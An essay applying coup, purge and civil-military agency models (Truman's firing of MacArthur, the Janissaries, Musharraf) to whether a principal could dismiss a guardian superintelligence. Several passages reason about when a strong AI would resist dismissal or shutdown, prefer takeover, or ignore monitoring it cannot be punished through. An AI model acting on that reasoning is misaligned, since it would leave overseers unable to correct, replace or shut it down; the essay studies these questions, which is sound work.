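# Dismissing, punishing and replacing an agent stronger than its principal

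## What makes a dismissal enforceable

A principal is a person or body that gives an agent a task to carry out and claims the right to end the arrangement. Shareholders are the principals of company directors, and a government is the principal of its army. The army is a difficult case because the government arms an agent that it may later want to remove. Governments still relieve generals of command, try them in military courts and give their posts to others. *Purging Militaries*, which introduces a dataset on authoritarian states, counts 1,007 military purges across 116 countries between 1965 and 2005.

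A guardian superintelligence would be an agent too. It is a so far hypothetical AI system, far more capable than any human institution, with a limited mandate to protect humanity or enforce certain rules. Its principal would be humanity, or some body acting for humanity. Whether that principal could remove it depends on what removal requires, and most experience with removing dangerous agents comes from armies.

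Removal can mean dismissal, punishment or replacement. Dismissal ends an agent's authority, with or without a penalty. Punishment imposes a loss on the agent for what it did, beyond the loss of its post. Replacement gives the agent's task and powers to another agent. Legal language does not always separate these. In US military law, "dismissal" is itself a penalty. Under section 1161 of title 10 of the US Code, as printed on govinfo, a commissioned officer can be dismissed only by sentence of a general court-martial, in commutation of such a sentence, or by order of the president in time of war. A president who takes away a general's command but leaves him his rank and pension has dismissed him in the wider sense defined above, without punishing him.

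To dismiss an agent for a fault, someone has to detect the fault, someone with authority has to decide that the agent must go, and someone has to enforce the decision if the agent refuses to leave. The political scientist Peter Feaver built his monitoring model of civil-military relations on detection. Punishment needs more enforcement than dismissal, because a prison has to hold the agent for years. Replacement needs a successor who can do the work and whom the agent's former subordinates will obey.

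Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, had only some of this in October 1999. He dismissed the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad, and named Ziauddin Butt to replace him. But only the army itself could carry out the order, and Musharraf's supporters refused to obey Butt. *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships* (Sudduth, 2016) reports that within 17 hours the army had taken the key state buildings and arrested both Butt and Sharif.

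### The general's choice

McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, built a small game around the old worry that an army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her. The ruler picks a general of competence θ (theta) and gives him military resources m. The product θm measures his strength. The ruler's own defences have strength 1, which fixes the scale: a general with θm = 9 is nine times as strong as whatever the ruler can put in his way. If he attempts a coup, he succeeds with probability

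p = θm / (θm + 1).

If the two sides are evenly matched, the agent's chance of winning a coup, p, is one half. Attempting a coup reduces his payoff by c whether or not he succeeds. Ruling is worth 1 to him, and defeat is worth 0 because it leaves him dead or in prison. His life under the existing order is worth b, which is between 0 and 1. A coup is therefore worth p − c on average, and if there is no other danger, he stays loyal as long as b is at least p − c.

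The model has "no concept of loyalty as an attribute", as McMahon and Slantchev put it. A general is loyal if he expects to gain nothing from a coup. They also assume that b + c is less than 1, so every general would seize power if he were certain to succeed.

Their general weighs a coup against his present post. An order of dismissal takes that post away, so the comparison changes. The adaptation that follows is not in McMahon and Slantchev's paper. Let d stand for what life after dismissal is worth to the agent. Resisting is still worth p − c, and the agent leaves when

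d ≥ p − c.

This is the compliance condition. As an example, suppose the cost of resisting is c = 0.1, a comfortable retirement is worth d = 0.45, and prison is worth d = 0.05, slightly better than the fate of a defeated plotter.

| Strength θm | Chance of success p | Value of resisting p − c | Offered retirement (0.45) | Facing prison (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | −0.01 | leaves | leaves |
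| 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | leaves | resists |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.80 | resists | resists |

The weak general leaves whether the ruler plans to retire or imprison him. The general who is as strong as the ruler's defences accepts retirement with a pension but fights imprisonment, and the strongest general refuses both. Solving the condition for θm shows that, with these numbers, the ruler can retire a general of strength up to about 1.22 but can imprison one only up to about 0.18, so offering retirement lets her remove an agent nearly seven times as strong.

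A general can also be loyal in his post and still rebel when told to leave it. Take θm = 1 and b = 0.5. A coup is worth 0.4, less than the post, so he doesn't attempt one while he has the job. The order that sends him to prison makes the coup worthwhile. Sudduth gives two more cases that look like this. President Milton Obote of Uganda tried to undermine his army commander, Idi Amin, and lost power to him in 1971. In Guinea-Bissau in 1998, President Vieira dismissed the chief of staff, Ansumane Mané, who promptly rebelled with his supporters in the military.

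### Punishing an agent and getting it to leave

The table shows that a harsher penalty makes a dismissal harder to enforce. Rulers face a similar choice when their opponents want them gone, and there is evidence of the same effect among them. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric, 2018) compares leaders who had presided over mass atrocities with leaders who had not. Before 1998, the two groups went into exile at almost the same rate. Since then, when states agreed to create the International Criminal Court and British police arrested Chile's former ruler Augusto Pinochet, the culpable leaders have been about six times less likely to go into exile. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines could retire to Hawaii, whereas Muammar Gaddafi of Libya fought until he died. Other things also changed in world politics after 1998, but a general change would have affected both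 groups, and the gap opened between leaders who had reason to fear a trial and those who did not.

Krcmaric does not conclude that the trials are a mistake. A leader who knows that atrocities will close off his exit has a reason not to commit them, so the threat that prolongs some wars may also prevent some crimes. He calls this trade-off the justice dilemma. It applies to agents in general, but a threat deters only if it is a credible sanction, meaning a dismissal or punishment that the agent expects the principal to carry out and could not profitably resist. This restriction matters a great deal for strong agents. Since the agent must keep at least p − c, the most that a principal can take from an agent whose post is worth b is b − (p − c). With b = 0.5, the ruler can take everything from the general at θm = 0.1, but only 0.1 at θm = 1. At θm = 9 the most she can take is −0.3, which means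 she would have to offer him a retirement worth 0.3 more than his job.

A purged rival who stays out of prison may come back to threaten the leader, as *The Logic of Autocratic Purges* (Political Violence at a Glance) points out. *The Killing Game* (Egorov and Sonin, 2005) models the choice between sparing and killing a defeated rival in an endlessly repeated struggle for a throne. A winner who spares the loser faces him again in the next round, while killing him brings a period of peace but puts the winner's own life at risk if he later loses to someone else. If a principal lets an agent retire with most of its strength, the compliance condition therefore has to keep holding after the agent leaves.

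The agent must also believe the offer. *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (Myerson 2008) models a leader who is tempted to deny costly debts to past supporters. A leader who answers to no third party can credibly recruit only limited support, and does better by organising the supporters into a court that could bring the leader down. A general may likewise doubt that a promised pension will be honoured. Suppose the general at θm = 1 thinks that the ruler will honour it with probability r and otherwise jail him once he has given up his troops. Then d is 0.45r + 0.05(1 − r), and he fights rather than leaves if r is below 0.875.

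### Removing the agent before it is strong

Sudduth's formal model is about a principal's choice between waiting for a better moment and acting before a worse one arrives. A group of officers could carry out a coup now with probability p₁, or later with probability p₂ if the dictator doesn't purge them. A purge of size e cuts the later probability to p₂/(1 + e). The officers tolerate the purge as long as this reduced probability is at least p₁, so the largest purge they will tolerate is e = p₂/p₁ − 1. If p₁ is 0.2 and p₂ is 0.5, the dictator can purge up to e = 1.5, which lowers the later probability to 0.2. No purge is safe if the officers are stronger now than they expect to be later (p₁ > p₂).

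We should therefore expect dictators to purge when the risk of a coup is low, although fear alone might suggest the opposite. Sudduth tested this on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries from 1969 to 2003 and reports strong support for it. One prediction was that dictators who took power by coup would purge most at the start, when nobody else could assemble enough officers to resist. Gaafar Nimeiry of Sudan, for example, removed three fellow plotters within months of taking power in 1969. One of them attempted a coup and failed.

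This result also affects how to read the long list of officers whom governments have removed. Rulers mostly avoid dismissals they expect officers to fight, so most of the dismissals on the list looked safe beforehand. Even a long list is therefore limited evidence about whether anyone can remove an agent at the height of its power. Sudduth's officers accept a loss today because they expect to recover as a group. An AI guardian that expects its makers to delete it would lack that reason to accept dismissal, so in this respect it would be a harder case.

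A ruler's earliest chance to protect herself from an agent she couldn't dismiss is when she makes the appointment. McMahon and Slantchev prove that a ruler never hires a general if she is sure that he will attempt a coup, because she does better to face her enemies alone. Pantoja, Gehlbach and Luo (2025), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of Autocracy*, object that the usual theory of principals and agents treats these roles as fixed, although in a dictatorship the agent can become the ruler. In the version of their model presented at the American Economic Association's *Models of Autocracy* (2026) session, competent agents have more reason to try to take power because they are more likely to win it and better at keeping it. Rulers therefore pick deputies who are neither too able nor too inept, and only able rulers risk very able ones. Gehlbach, in *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent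 and Present*, offers Kemal Atatürk and his gifted deputy İsmet İnönü as an example of the rare good match, and Idi Amin as an example of a ruler too incompetent to trust anyone as a deputy. Compared with a superintelligence, every human government is likewise too incompetent to trust it in that role.

### An enemy outside

So far the general has had only the ruler to beat. In McMahon and Slantchev's full model there is also an outside threat of strength T, which may be a foreign army or a rebellion, and which does not go away when the government changes. Officers in Mali overthrew their president in March 2012 and then had to deal with the same Tuareg rebels. Whoever leads the army beats this enemy with probability

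q = θm / (θm + T).

A loyal general enjoys b only if he survives the enemy, so loyalty is worth qb. A plotter has to win twice, so a coup is worth pq − c. The general stays loyal when the second is no larger than the first, or

q(p − b) ≤ c.

The strong general has θm = 9, p = 0.9 and c = 0.1 as before, and his post is worth b = 0.5. Against a weak enemy of T = 1, q is 0.9 and the left side is 0.36, well above the cost of a coup, so he is disloyal. Against an enemy of T = 81, q is 0.1 and the left side is 0.04, so he stays loyal. He switches at T = 27, three times his own strength. A dangerous enemy also makes him easier to dismiss. At T = 81, successful resistance would leave him in charge of a war he would probably lose, so resisting is worth −0.01 and he would accept even prison.

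When the enemy is weak, the ruler in the model can still keep the general loyal by giving him less. With T = 1, holding θm to about 1.88 prevents coups, but it also lowers the general's probability of beating the enemy to 0.65, from 0.9 at full strength. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that a ruler who knows the size of the threat can always protect herself from her own army this way, though doing so sometimes weakens the defence she hired it to provide.

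The ruler is again at risk when the general knows more about the enemy than she does. If she believes the threat is large, she arms him to meet it, and if it turns out to be small, he has both the means and the motive for a coup. Armies tend to have this advantage because judging threats is part of their work. A guardian superintelligence would have a much greater one, because its principal might have no estimate of the danger except the guardian's own.

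The direct evidence for the model is modest. McMahon and Slantchev cite studies which found coups less likely in wartime and in international crises, but the original researchers explain the pattern differently, for instance by the lack of opportunity to plot while fighting. McMahon and Slantchev's own data cover 27 senior Iraqi commanders from the last two years of the war with Iran, 19 of whom Saddam Hussein kept or promoted afterwards. That supports their claim that rulers want competent generals even in quieter times, but has little bearing on whether an enemy keeps generals obedient.

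Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, raises the more basic objection that an army can also be disloyal by standing aside and letting the rebels win. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they may feel little need to save the old one. Paine argues that a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement threatens the whole elite, officers included. The objection applies fully to a guardian AI. A pandemic or an invading state could kill people without endangering the software that guards them, and such a threat would give the guardian no reason to stay loyal.

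### As the agent's strength grows without limit

As θm grows and everything else stays fixed, both p and q approach 1, so the ruler's defences and any outside enemy of fixed strength stop mattering. The loyalty condition becomes 1 − b ≤ c, which McMahon and Slantchev rule out by assuming that every general is a would-be ruler. The compliance condition becomes d ≥ 1 − c. With c = 0.1, life after dismissal would have to be worth at least 0.9 times as much as ruling. For an agent that could take over at almost no cost, it would have to be worth nearly as much as ruling. Neither condition includes a penalty because nobody can impose one, so the agent is restrained only by how much it values staying loyal or leaving.

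The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point from the AI's side in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* He compares an AI's best "rogue" option with its best alternative, considering the chance of success, how bad failure would be, what the AI would have to do along the way, and how good the alternative is. When takeover is easy and there are many routes to it, most of these factors stop mattering, because the AI need not fear failure and can probably find another route if it has scruples about one. Even a slight preference for the world in which it has taken over is then enough for it to choose takeover.

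How much such an AI would value the alternative is an open question. A reader commenting on Carlsmith's earlier essay *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* guessed "very close to zero", expecting almost no overlap between the AI's values and ours. If d is 0 and c is 0.1, the compliance condition already fails at θm = 0.12, when the agent has about one ninth of the principal's strength. An AI that shared many human aims could be far easier to retire, since a world run by people would contain much of what it wanted.

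Carlsmith doubts that p has to go to 1. The first superintelligence would arrive in a world full of slightly weaker AI systems, some of them already working to guard it, and rival developers would have strong systems of their own. In the model, the 1 in the denominator of p would grow along with θm. If the forces on the principal's side have strength 900, a guardian of strength 900 again has an even chance and would accept a retirement worth 0.45. But those forces are AI agents too, as Carlsmith also recognizes. They might join the guardian, or each stop taking orders, and then the principal's side would have strength 1 again.

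### What the model leaves out

Real coups need many people. Plotters have to recruit in secret, trust one another not to back out, and win over or neutralise units that know nothing of the plan. McMahon and Slantchev leave this coordination problem out of their model, though they suggest it may be what kept the generals of very large armies, such as the Soviet one, from rebelling. The model therefore probably overstates the danger from human agents. A single AI system, or many copies of one, would have much less trouble coordinating, so the omission distorts the model less in that case. The game also ends after one round, whereas a real ruler whose war is suddenly over still has the army she built for it.

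The largest omission is an agent that values obedience for its own sake. Plenty of officers leave when told to because they think soldiers should, and students of civil-military relations have long treated an apolitical professional culture as a means of control. If obeying a dismissal is worth v to the agent, the compliance condition becomes d + v ≥ p − c. For an agent that is certain to win, with c = 0.1, v must be at least 0.45 if the principal offers retirement and at least 0.85 if she intends prison. AI researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction, shutdown and replacement even where it could prevent them, and the off-switch game is an attempt to derive such a preference from an AI's uncertainty about what people want. A principal learns little about v by dismissing agents that are too weak to refuse, because at θm = 0.1 even an agent with v = 0 leaves quietly.

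## Truman removes General MacArthur, 1951

When President Harry Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur on 11 April 1951, MacArthur began handing over his commands as soon as he heard. He had looked like an agent too strong for his principal to dismiss. He commanded both the United Nations forces fighting in Korea and the Allied occupation of Japan, and he was a hero of the Second World War, while Truman was unpopular.

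### From the first breach to the handover

Truman wanted to keep the war inside Korea because he thought Europe mattered more in the contest with the Soviet Union. MacArthur wanted to extend the war to China. According to Korean War Online's *The Relief of MacArthur*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, their conflict began in the summer of 1950 over Formosa, now Taiwan. In August MacArthur wrote a message for a veterans' convention insisting that the United States keep control of the island at any cost, which contradicted American policy. Truman made him withdraw it and, the same day, discussed relieving him of the Korean command but decided against it.

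In autumn 1950 MacArthur sent all his forces towards the Chinese border, although his instructions allowed only South Korean troops there. When China intervened and drove his army back, he publicly blamed Washington's restrictions. Truman later said he should have dismissed MacArthur then, but had not wanted to appear to be punishing him for a failed offensive. Instead, on 5 December, he ordered officials to clear all public statements on foreign and military policy in advance. The order went to every executive department, though Truman meant it for MacArthur. MacArthur made two more uncleared statements in February and March 1951.

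On 20 March the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, told MacArthur that the president was about to announce that the United Nations would discuss a settlement. Four days later MacArthur published his own offer to negotiate with the enemy's commanders and hinted that the war might otherwise spread to China's coast and interior. On 5 April Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, made public a letter in which MacArthur had written that there was "no substitute for victory". The next day Truman wrote "Rank insubordination" in his diary, as quoted in the Truman Library Institute's *This Day in History* (2016).

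Truman had already decided to dismiss MacArthur, but he kept this to himself and asked for advice. His assistant Averell Harriman thought Truman should have fired MacArthur two years earlier. The secretary of defense, George Marshall, feared that Congress would hold up military funds, but he agreed with Harriman after rereading two years of messages. The secretary of state, Dean Acheson, supported the dismissal only if the Joint Chiefs were unanimous. The chiefs met at the Pentagon on 8 April and unanimously supported it. The army's chief of staff, General Collins, later testified that Truman was entitled to a field commander "more responsive to the will of the President".

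Truman wanted the secretary of the army, who was visiting Korea, to take the dismissal order to MacArthur's home in Tokyo, but a power failure in Pusan kept the instructions from reaching him. Then the news began to leak, so Truman sent the order about twenty hours early. Even so, one of MacArthur's aides heard it first on the radio and told MacArthur's wife, who told him. The Joint Chiefs backed the firing but thought Truman's administration had "bungled" it, as Time reported during the hearings that followed.

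In an order reproduced by the Truman Library (1951), Truman told MacArthur to turn over his commands "effective at once" to Lieutenant General Matthew Ridgway, who led the Eighth Army in Korea. MacArthur had a subordinate, General Hickey, telephone Ridgway, and he put Hickey in charge until Ridgway could fly to Tokyo. General James Van Fleet took over the Eighth Army.

Many Americans were furious about the dismissal. MacArthur came home to what American Heritage describes as a triumphal welcome, addressed both houses of Congress on 19 April and made speeches that looked to many people like a presidential campaign. Two Senate committees held hearings from 3 May to 27 June, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. MacArthur testified that the Joint Chiefs shared his view of the war, but they contradicted him.

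The historian H. W. Brands argues in Smithsonian magazine's *The Redacted Testimony That Fully Explains Why General MacArthur Was Fired* that the secret part of the hearings hurt MacArthur most. The air force chief, Hoyt Vandenberg, told the senators that Korea was already using 80 to 85 percent of the country's tactical air capacity. Other witnesses explained that China was also holding back, since its aircraft had not attacked the American ports and bases. Republican senators quietly stopped looking to MacArthur as an alternative to Truman. MacArthur never learned why, because the testimony remained secret until the 1970s. The committees finally issued a statement of national unity and passed no judgement on the firing.

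### Why he simply left

MacArthur commanded a huge force, but he could have turned almost none of it against the president, and the compliance condition depends on that share. His staff and troops took orders from whoever held the office of commander. MacArthur and his headquarters learned of his removal from the same radio bulletin, and his own staff then helped pass the command to Ridgway. In 1999, Pakistan's army refused to pass the command to Musharraf's named successor. The Joint Chiefs' agreement to MacArthur's removal also mattered, because an officer in Tokyo who wanted to hold out for him would have had the head of every service against him.

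MacArthur also left on generous terms. Truman praised him as "one of our greatest commanders" and let him travel wherever he chose. MacArthur kept his rank and honours, and once home he could attack the policy he had been ordered not to criticise, and even hope to replace Truman by winning an election. He had so little chance of resisting successfully that he would probably have gone even on much worse terms, so the generosity did more to limit the political damage to Truman than to secure MacArthur's obedience.

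MacArthur's popularity protected him for a time. According to HistoryNet, the diplomat John Foster Dulles advised Truman in 1950 to bring MacArthur home and retire him, and Truman answered that the general's "heroic standing" made this hard. History News Network's *Why Did Truman Fire MacArthur?* focuses on the delay of more than seven months between the day Truman first discussed the dismissal and the day he ordered it. MacArthur's popularity made the order hard for Truman to give but gave the general no means of refusing it.

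### Working, shirking and the expected penalty

Peter Feaver gives the firing a large role in his agency theory of civil-military relations, set out in *Armed Servants*. Civilians give officers the job of defending the country and then choose how closely to monitor them. The more burdensome close monitoring is, the less of it civilians do. Officers choose whether to "work" or to "shirk". Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, explains that an officer works when he does the task by the civilians' criteria and shirks when he follows his own preferences instead. A shirking officer can be very busy. Owens (2003), in *Civilian Rumsfeld*, notes that shirking includes foot-dragging and leaks to the press as well as open disobedience.

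An officer shirks if he gains more from it than he expects to lose. Let g be his gain from having his own way, x the chance that the civilians detect it, y the chance that they punish what they detect, and L the loss they then impose. He shirks when

g > xyL.

As an example, take g = 10 and L = 100. The table gives the expected penalty, xyL, for two levels of monitoring.

| Chance of punishment if detected (y) | Distant monitoring (x = 0.3) | Close monitoring (x = 0.9) |
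|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15: works | 45: works |
| 0.2 | 6: shirks | 18: works |
| 0.1 | 3: shirks | 9: shirks |

When punishment is likely, the officer works even without close monitoring, so monitoring him closely wastes effort. When y is 0.2, close monitoring makes him work, and it is worthwhile if it burdens the civilians less than his shirking would. When y is 0.1, close monitoring lets them see him shirk but doesn't stop him.

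MacArthur shirked publicly, through statements in the newspapers, so Truman was certain to find out and only the prospect of punishment could restrain MacArthur. With the numbers above, he would continue as long as he thought the chance of punishment was below 10 percent, and each breach that Truman left unpunished gave him a reason to think it was low.

In Feaver's account, as Owens reports it, the firing changed what other officers expected. During the Cold War, officers often disagreed with civilians but mostly worked, because monitoring was fairly easy and they thought punishment fairly likely. In the 1990s the disagreements grew and officers doubted that President Bill Clinton would punish anyone, so they shirked even though civilians monitored them closely. In the example, either change alone makes the closely watched officer start to shirk, whether y falls from 0.2 to 0.1 or y stays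 at 0.2 and g rises from 10 to 20.

How much the firing deterred anyone is uncertain. Colonel Stephen Danner studied four later conflicts between generals and civilian leaders and found that it did little to restrain strong-willed officers. Ridgway, the closest to it in time, was the least affected. Danner saw its influence clearly only in the Vietnam War, on General Westmoreland and President Johnson. Four cases are few, but they are evidence against the idea that the firing disciplined a generation of officers.

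In *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (2025), Maurer also objects that Feaver assumes rational actors and leaves out personal relationships. The letter to Martin illustrates the problem. MacArthur testified that he could scarcely recall it, though it was the breach that finally led to his removal. If he was telling the truth, he had not weighed the risk of punishment when he wrote it.

MacArthur also had more than one principal. Congress shares control of the armed forces with the president, and by writing to an opposition leader he was appealing to Congress against the president. Many scholars expect officers to gain freedom when the two disagree. Harnly tested this on three disputes involving the air force and found that officers did not reliably gain it. For instance, President Obama supported the air force's plan to retire its A-10 attack aircraft, but Congress controlled the money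 and forbade it. MacArthur also gained little from the division, because Congress could listen to him but could not restore his command.

Feaver's game assumes that civilians can impose the penalty once they decide to. If an agent can stop them, y is 0 and so is the expected penalty, however closely they monitor the agent and however large L is. People who caught a guardian superintelligence exceeding its mandate but had no way to remove it would be in this position. They would still learn from monitoring that they were in danger, but the guardian would have no reason to care that they knew.

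### When civilians dare to punish

Clinton could legally have dismissed Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, but did not. In late 1992 and early 1993 Powell worked against Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly in the military, and the plan failed. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, compare this with MacArthur's case because they see little doubt that both men were insubordinate. They connect the different outcomes to how much the issue matters to the civilian leader and whether the military supports the punishment.

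Truman's dispute with MacArthur was about whether to risk a general war with China, and Truman had the backing of the Joint Chiefs, which Acheson had made a condition of his own support. Clinton plainly lacked such backing. Powell was the country's most senior officer, popular and politically skilled, and Clinton's relations with the military were poor from the start. To punish Powell, Clinton would have needed support from the officers Powell led.

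Bessner and Lorber drew their theory from these two cases, so the cases cannot also test it. The second condition is still plausible, and it affects how reassuring the MacArthur case should be. Truman could punish one general because he had other generals of equal standing on his side. A principal with a single guardian AI and no other system of similar ability would lack that support.

### Relief, trial and the end of a tour

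Truman used the mildest formal power available to him, relief from command, which takes away an officer's post but leaves him in the service. No one doubts that a president can do this, according to Brookings' *Does the president have the power to fire or punish military officers?* (2025), whereas the law limits dismissal from the service, as described earlier. Relief can still be a penalty, because three- and four-star generals hold their rank through their posts. Most who lose their posts would rather retire than drop to a lower grade, with less pay and a smaller pension.

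A court-martial can impose real punishment, but it needs far more cooperation than a dismissal. Someone has to arrest the accused, and other officers have to try him and make sure he serves his sentence. Punishing MacArthur this way would have required officers to convict the most famous soldier in the country while crowds were cheering him. A court-martial also works only while the officers who run it obey the law rather than the accused.

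A general who expects a trial has less reason to accept his removal without resisting, and retirement may not protect him from one. Maurer, citing the military code, writes that retired officers remain liable to court-martial, but Brookings doubts that the government could recall a retired officer to face one without his consent.

When an officer serves a fixed tour of duty, nobody has to detect a fault to remove him. He has known the date for years, so leaving is no disgrace and gives him no sudden reason to act against his superiors. Regular rotation also gives a commander less time to gather personally loyal followers. MacArthur had been in Japan since 1945 with no set date to leave, and when his superiors in Washington asked him to come home for talks in 1949, he replied that he was too busy.

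American law sets terms for senior military officers but allows them to be cut short. According to Just Security, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs serves a statutory four-year term "at the pleasure of the President". On 2 April 2026 the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, used this kind of power on the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, who would normally have stayed until 2027. According to ABC News' *Hegseth ousts Army Chief of Staff Gen. Randy George* (2026), Hegseth asked George to retire immediately and the Pentagon announced that he was doing so. George's deputy, General Christopher LaNeve, became acting chief under the normal rule of succession. The army has two four-star generals at the top partly so that the deputy can take over in this way.

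Hegseth said in September that the Pentagon had eliminated about one in five generals and admirals since Trump returned to office, by firing them or cutting their positions (CBS News, *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department"*, 2026). Congress has so far mostly tried to find out more about such removals. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) describes bills that would make the secretary notify Congress in writing within five days of removing certain senior officers. Generals have far more firepower than Hegseth or Congress, yet the dispute is about whether he uses his power fairly, and no one seriously questions whether the officers will leave when dismissed.

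### Obedience as a professional norm

The political scientist Samuel Huntington would have said that this is because they are professionals. In *The Soldier and the State* (1957) he proposed "objective control", in which civilians give officers autonomy in military matters, and officers in return keep out of politics and serve any legitimate government. The profession rests on expertise, a duty to society and a strong sense of belonging to one body. An officer trained in it obeys mainly because obedience is part of being a good officer, rather than because of threats. General James Slife, whom the Trump administration dismissed in February 2025, sounded like Huntington's ideal when he said that civilian leaders "deserve to have generals they trust", in a statement carried by Good Morning America.

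Feaver replied that the Cold War did not follow Huntington's plan. Civilians regularly interfered in military affairs and officers became more political, yet the armed forces remained under control. *Principled Agents*, published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, combines the two explanations, keeping Feaver's framework but arguing that each service's culture shapes how it complies.

MacArthur's conduct fits neither man's theory perfectly. He ignored the norm against political statements for months, but he obeyed the order to leave within minutes. He had no realistic way to resist, so his leaving reveals little about his own principles and more about everyone else's. He was weak against Truman because Hickey, Ridgway and the troops below them took it for granted that a dismissed general no longer commands, and presumably few of them were thinking about penalties. In the notation of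 the previous section, the v that protected Truman belonged mostly to MacArthur's subordinates, and it kept MacArthur's p close to 0. A guardian superintelligence that carried out its own decisions would have no such subordinates, so its principal would depend on the guardian's own v.

American officers swear their oath to the Constitution and owe obedience only to lawful orders. Maurer finds that the law doesn't settle what a general should do when a president gives an order that looks lawful but that the general believes would violate citizens' rights. He thinks officers are poorly placed to decide such questions themselves. An officer who decides wrongly can usually still be removed. A guardian AI that had learned to obey only legitimate orders would also have to judge whether the order dismissing it was legitimate, and no one could overrule it by force.

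## The Ottoman sultans replace the Janissaries, 1807 and 1826

The Ottoman sultans Selim III and Mahmud II wanted to replace the Janissary Corps, an army that had removed several sultans. Selim lost his throne in 1807 because of the attempt. Mahmud destroyed the corps in a day in June 1826 and then executed many of the survivors.

### From household slaves to kingmakers

The Janissaries began as slave infantry in the sultan's household. *The Grand Strategy of the Ottoman Empire, 1826-1841* (Şimşek, 2015) describes how officials collected non-Muslim boys and young men aged eight to twenty, at one time taking one from every forty households. The most talented went to the palace school. The rest worked on farms in Anatolia, where they learned Turkish and became Muslims before they joined the corps. Janissaries lived in barracks, apart from the population, and were not supposed to marry or practise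 a trade. The sultans wanted soldiers with no ties that could compete with their loyalty to the dynasty.

From about 1600 the empire needed more men for its wars than this system produced, and the last collection of boys probably took place in the early 1700s. By the end of the 1700s the Janissaries had settled into town life and made alliances with courtiers, religious scholars and provincial magnates. People traded the tickets that entitled a Janissary to his pay, and in 1811 the state was paying 114,497 ticket holders. Few of them went to war. When the government wanted 30,000 men from its salaried troops in 1791, the Janissaries offered 6,000, and Selim was later told in a report to expect no more than 1,000 to reach the front.

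The Janissaries were much more formidable in the capital. Yildiz (2017), in *Crisis and Rebellion in the Ottoman Empire*, describes the routine of revolts there. The rebels gathered at the Meat Square by the Janissary barracks, summoned the senior religious scholars (the ulema), and asked them for a fatwa, a legal opinion, approving the execution of certain ministers or the removal of the sultan. Afterwards the rebels obtained an amnesty, usually in writing, and often money or appointments. *The Ottoman Empire in the Age of Revolutions*, the introduction to the same book, counts about 19 uprisings in Istanbul between 1622 and 1826, six of which deposed a sultan. Rebels who deposed a sultan could therefore expect a pardon from his successor, who owed them the throne.

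Mahmud learned in 1814 and 1815 that ordinary discipline could do little to control the Janissaries. On the palace's orders, the corps's commander, Seyyid Mehmed Agha, executed three well-known junior officers. When he arrested more the following year, fifteen junior officers seized him and freed his prisoners. They asked the government to dismiss him and killed him when it refused. Mahmud did nothing about it and avoided confronting the corps until the early 1820s. A commander needed the help of some Janissaries to punish others, and by then too many of them expected to be punished next.

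### Selim's second army

Selim began his Nizam-ı Cedid, or New Order, in 1792. Foreign officers trained its regiments of long-serving conscripts in European methods, and it had its own treasury, so it did not depend on the Janissaries for men, training or money. By 1806 it had 25,000 men on its rolls in Istanbul and the provinces, while the state listed only about 10,000 Janissaries as active.

The taxes that paid for the new army were unpopular, and Balkan magnates fiercely resisted its recruiters and garrisons. In February 1807 a British fleet sailed past the Dardanelles forts and anchored near the capital. It left without doing serious damage, but according to Istanbul Tarihi's *Istanbul During the Events of 1807 and 1808*, the residents lost faith in Selim and his officials.

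The revolt began on 25 May among the auxiliary soldiers who guarded the Bosphorus forts. They had heard that they would have to wear New Order uniforms. Yildiz traces the rumour to an ambitious pasha who had told his own recruits he would turn them into New Order soldiers. *Vaka-yi selimiyye or the Selimiyye incident*, a doctoral thesis on the revolt, finds that the government never tried to impose the uniforms, and that its attempt to station New Order troops in the forts set off the revolt. The auxiliaries could thus see the troops likely to replace them moving in beside them.

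Artillerymen, Janissaries and civilians joined them on the march into the city. Selim abolished his new army and let the rebels kill eleven statesmen, but on 29 May they deposed him and put his cousin Mustafa IV on the throne. About 15 people died. The New Order regiments in the capital stayed idle throughout. Selim had given up his only means of refusing the next demand when he disbanded them, and the rebels had good reason to think he would rebuild them if he stayed on the throne.

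The revolt had other causes besides fear of replacement. Yildiz points to inflation, poor harvests, war and the resentment of statesmen whom Selim's circle had shut out of power, and rejects the traditional story that reactionaries brought down enlightened reformers. The deputy grand vizier and the head of the ulema supported the rebels. But these grievances were widespread, and fear of replacement helps explain why the revolt started in the forts and why the rebels wanted the new army abolished.

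### The danger of a visible successor

An example with invented numbers shows why a half-built replacement can be worse than none. Suppose an army has strength 3 and the ruler's other defences have strength 1, so a revolt would succeed with probability 3/4. If success is worth 1, failure is worth 0, and revolting loses the army 0.1 either way, a revolt is worth 0.65. The army stays loyal if its present position is worth 0.7. The ruler then starts training a second force, which will have strength 2 when it is ready. Once it is ready, a revolt would succeed with probability 3/(3 + 1 + 2), or 1/2, and be worth only 0.4, so the old army would accept a retirement worth 0.45.

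But the old army can anticipate this. If we ignore what it would earn while waiting, it can revolt now for 0.65 or wait for a retirement worth 0.45, so it revolts while the second force is still in training. It would take the retirement if it learned of the second force only once that force was ready. In Sudduth's model no purge of such an army is safe, and here the ruler caused that herself by starting to build a replacement.

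In 1808 Alemdar Mustafa Pasha, a provincial strongman from the Danube, marched on Istanbul to restore Selim. Mustafa IV had Selim killed, and Alemdar made the young Mahmud sultan instead. The two revived the new army under another name, Sekban-ı Cedid. In November the Janissaries heard that their corps would soon be abolished, and they rebelled again and killed Alemdar. Mahmud fought back with 4,000 to 5,000 men and the guns of his fleet. Şimşek puts the rebel dead at 4,000 to 5,000 and the sultan's losses at between 150 and 600 soldiers. One estimate puts the dead from all of that year's violence at 15,000, which Istanbul Tarihi considers a bit exaggerated.

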